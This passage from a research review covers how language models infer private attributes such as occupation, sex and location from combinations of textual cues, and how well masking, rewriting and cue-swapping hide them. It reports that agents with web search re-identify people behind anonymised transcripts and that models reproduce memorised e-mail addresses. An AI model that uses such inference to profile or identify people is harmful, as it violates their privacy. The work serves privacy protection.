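In a separate check, the researchers ran the verifier on every smaller subset of the larger groups that senders wanted to hide. They report the results only through the scores of programs that try to find the groups. The best program, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 75.4 out of 100 under the standard rules, which give only partial credit for an incomplete group. Its score rose to 80.3 under rules that gave an incomplete group full credit for completeness if the missed cues were not enough to reveal the attribute. Removing only some of the cues was therefore enough to hide the attribute in some groups.

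### Checks without the answer

The verifier was given the true value, which could have made it too ready to see a connection. It is easier to accept that a juice box fits diabetes than to think of diabetes after reading about a juice box. The researchers therefore gave 500 groups to models from other developers, including three from families that had played no part in building the messages. When given the true value, each of these three judged 84% to 92% of the groups to be revealing. Without it, their first guess was right for 67% to 71%, compared with an average of 20% by chance. At least one of the three guessed correctly for 80% of the groups, and all three did for 56%.

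These blind guesses support the claim that the groups reveal private facts, but the researchers report them only for complete groups, so the results do not show how many correct guesses would become wrong without one of the cues.

Four of the researchers also reviewed 795 groups, with two reviewers for each group. Both reviewers agreed that no single cue strongly identified the attribute in 99% of the groups. Both judged the complete group sufficient in 77% of cases, and at least one did in 95%. The reviewers saw the judgments of several language models before settling on their final answers, but when they disagreed with the models, they were nearly always stricter.

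Real text probably contains more cues that can substitute for a missing one. The researchers searched 700 human-written documents and found 20 groups of cues that passed their quality check, all about occupation and from congressional speeches or arguments before the US Supreme Court. Four language models searched these documents for evidence of the speaker's occupation. On average, each model found about half of the cues in the marked group, along with others that the researchers had not marked, such as a senator's reference to town-hall meetings. Deleting the marked phrases would have left these other cues. The constructed messages contain fewer such cues because the quality check tested for leaks outside the marked phrases.

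People must find the cues in a message before they can remove them. In another test, reviewers who worked without help earned 17% of the available credit for finding the groups that the sender wanted to hide, while Claude Opus 5 earned 58%.

### Identifiers and context

Standard anonymisation software removes explicit identifiers such as names and addresses. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with methods that also rewrite contextual cues. They had a language model guess eight attributes from two collections of Reddit-style texts, before and after each treatment. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for one collection, SynthPAI, which consists of invented comments.

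| Attribute | Original text | Identifiers masked | Adversarial rewriting | Intent-based rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 32.8 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Occupation | 70.7 | 63.4 | 12.7 | 33.8 |
| Education | 69.0 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Income | 74.5 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| Gender | 94.3 | 82.9 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| All eight attributes | 60.7 | 49.9 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Usefulness of the text (original = 1) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

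In adversarial rewriting, a method that Staab and colleagues published in 2025, one language model tries to infer the writer's personal attributes and another revises the text using the first model's feedback. Shen and colleagues' method first identifies what the writer is trying to communicate, then keeps the personal details that serve this purpose and weakens the others.

Masking identifiers removes most of the information about location, since a place name is often the strongest cue. But it lowers accuracy for occupation by only 7 percentage points, because people reveal their occupation through the tasks, tools and colleagues they mention, which are not identifiers. Adversarial rewriting lowers accuracy for occupation by 58 points.

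Gender is the hardest of these attributes to hide. Even after adversarial rewriting, the model infers it correctly for 75.6% of the texts, compared with 50% by chance. Lift over this chance rate falls from 0.89 to 0.51.

The effect of masking also depends on the texts. In the other collection, PersonalReddit, masking lowered overall accuracy from 65.0% to 41.1%, and adversarial rewriting lowered it only slightly further, to 36.5%. Masking had its largest effects on location, where accuracy fell from 59.3% to 10.2%, and place of birth, where it fell from 54.9% to 15.5%. It did not help with income, where accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.5%.

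The three treatments make the text less useful in different ways. Masked text keeps most of the original wording but is hard to read, with a readability score of 0.29 on SynthPAI. Adversarial rewriting scores 0.99 for readability but changes much more of the wording. The intent-based method leaves the text most useful, at 0.92, but on SynthPAI it protects privacy less than adversarial rewriting does. Its advantage also depends on a judgment about which details a message needs, and other researchers might judge this differently.

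*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also found, in longer documents, that most of the information survives when only identifiers are removed. The study started with clinical descriptions and court judgments that software had already de-identified. It measured leakage much as *QuasiLeak-Bench* measures lift, but set zero at the model's guess without any text. Leakage was 0.84 for the clinical descriptions and 0.56 for the judgments. The researchers' program then edited leftover cues to a person's sex or occupation, for example by changing "he" to "they", and leakage fell by about a quarter, to 0.64 and 0.42. In the clinical descriptions, the concordance for sex fell from 0.89 to 0.72, where 0.5 would mean that the model could not tell men from women.

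### Replacing a cue with a false one

Someone who wants to hide a fact can also change a cue instead of deleting it. Duong and colleagues tested this by reversing every reference to sex that their program would have blanked out, writing "she" for "he" and "wife" for "husband". This produced the lowest leakage score, 0.54, of the methods they compared on the clinical descriptions. The score counts only increases in the model's confidence in the true answer, so a model that is confidently wrong gets the same score as one that has learned nothing.

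The concordance for sex was 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82 once the answers are reversed. Duong and colleagues confirmed this by telling the model about the swap, which raised its average probability for the true sex from 0.25 to 0.77 on the same text. Swapping a cue, unlike deleting it, leaves its weight similar in size but with the wrong sign, which a reader who knows about the swap can correct.

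*AgentDoxx* (2026) describes tests of how well AI agents with web search can identify the people behind 143 anonymised transcripts, which is a different task from guessing an attribute. Masking names changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one agent still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts. Randomly corrupting personal details, which leaves no rule that a reader could reverse, changed 0.85% of the characters and lowered the average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%.

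Deleting or rewording cues can also lower accuracy with few changes to the text if the edits are in the right places. Paraphrasing the transcripts after masking the names changed 1.50% of the characters and left accuracy at 45.9%. Paraphrasing only the most revealing passages changed 0.91% of the characters and gave nearly the same protection, with accuracy at 48.4%. Corrupting details also makes the text false, which the character count doesn't measure.

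Yan and colleagues report that combining two methods has a much larger effect, reducing the accuracy of attribute inference on open models from around 50% to below 5%. One method rewrites revealing words, and the other adds a string of text that makes the model refuse to answer. Even when the model refuses, a human reader could still use any cues that the rewriting left behind.

### One cue at a time

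These anonymisation experiments edit many cues at once, so they cannot show what a single cue contributes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tests single removals more closely, using GPT-5-mini to simulate survey respondents, each described by a list of attributes. The researchers ranked the attributes by influence, using Shapley values, and withheld the leading ones in turn. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the one ranked second became the most influential in 13 of 15 survey outcomes.

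Withholding the three most influential attributes together changed 53% of the answers. Much of this was noise, since about 30% of the answers changed when the researchers repeated an identical request. When they listed the three attributes as "not recorded" instead of leaving them out, 54% of the answers changed. The model therefore seems to have treated attributes marked "not recorded" much like omitted ones.

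At the other extreme, an inference can depend almost entirely on one cue. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce e-mail addresses and phone numbers from their training data when given the text that came before them. The largest model they tested reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses, usually when the prompt already contained most of the address, for example because it included the person's name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between prompt and address averaged 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures. Below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. The researchers compared different prompts instead of deleting the name from the same one, but the pattern suggests that few of the addresses would be recoverable without it.

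### How far language models add up cues

According to *Model Hypnosis* (2026), cues have largely additive effects on the log-odds of a language model's output, although the model does not have to add up weights as naive Bayes does.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a more general sum that can reproduce a model's output exactly, whichever words are hidden. It has a term for each word and for each combination of words, and a combination's term counts only if all of its words are visible. For two cues, A and B, the term for the combination is

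interaction = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

The interaction between two cues is zero if their effects on the log-odds add up. Suppose a model's log-odds for diabetes are −2.0 with neither of two phrases, −1.2 with only the first, −1.0 with only the second and 0.8 with both. The interaction is then 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. Removing the first phrase from the complete message lowers the log-odds by 1.8, of which 0.8 is the phrase's own effect and 1.0 is the interaction. Testing the first phrase without the second would miss more than half of this drop.

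Twenty words have more than a million possible interactions, but only a small fraction of these have much effect on the output. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that the important interactions are often hierarchical: when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. A search that starts with single cues and builds on the promising ones should therefore work better on language models than on parity.

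*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that removing one cue from a prompt made the model Gemma 4 rely more on another, a header that invoked authority. The header's effect grew by 0.54 nats, about half the weight of the muddy boots cue. It would not have changed if the effects of the cues simply added together.

A model may also underweight the base rate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by showing them evidence about questions on which they already leaned towards an answer. Bayes' rule counts the log-odds of this earlier leaning in full, but the models gave them a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of 2.0 for an answer and then sees evidence that contributes −1.5. Under Bayes' rule, the total is 0.5 and the answer stays the same. If the model counts only half of its earlier leaning, the total is −0.5 and the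 answer changes. Removing that evidence would then change the answer back, although under Bayes' rule the answer would be the same with or without it.

In the same experiments, attributing the evidence to a tool added to the weight of the evidence and made the models discount their earlier leaning more steeply. Because the second effect depends on how strong that leaning was, no single fixed weight can describe the attribution's effect.

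Models may also handle evidence against an answer differently from evidence for it. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), supporting evidence made every model more confident. Bayes' rule would predict that conflicting evidence lowers both confidence and accuracy, but this happened only with GPT-4o, and only when the researchers asked it to state its confidence in words. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. If the asymmetry persists, adding a misleading cue to a message could protect the writer less than adding up the cues' weights would suggest.

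Most of these experiments used artificial prompts or factual questions, so they do not establish how well a sum describes what a model infers from a personal message. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) comes closer. It covers several kinds of cue that a user is Black, and how often a model inferred this varied greatly with both the cue and the model. OLMo-2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its responses changed more with the dialect than those of any other model tested. Removing a cue can therefore change how a model responds to someone even if the cue did not affect what the model inferred about them.
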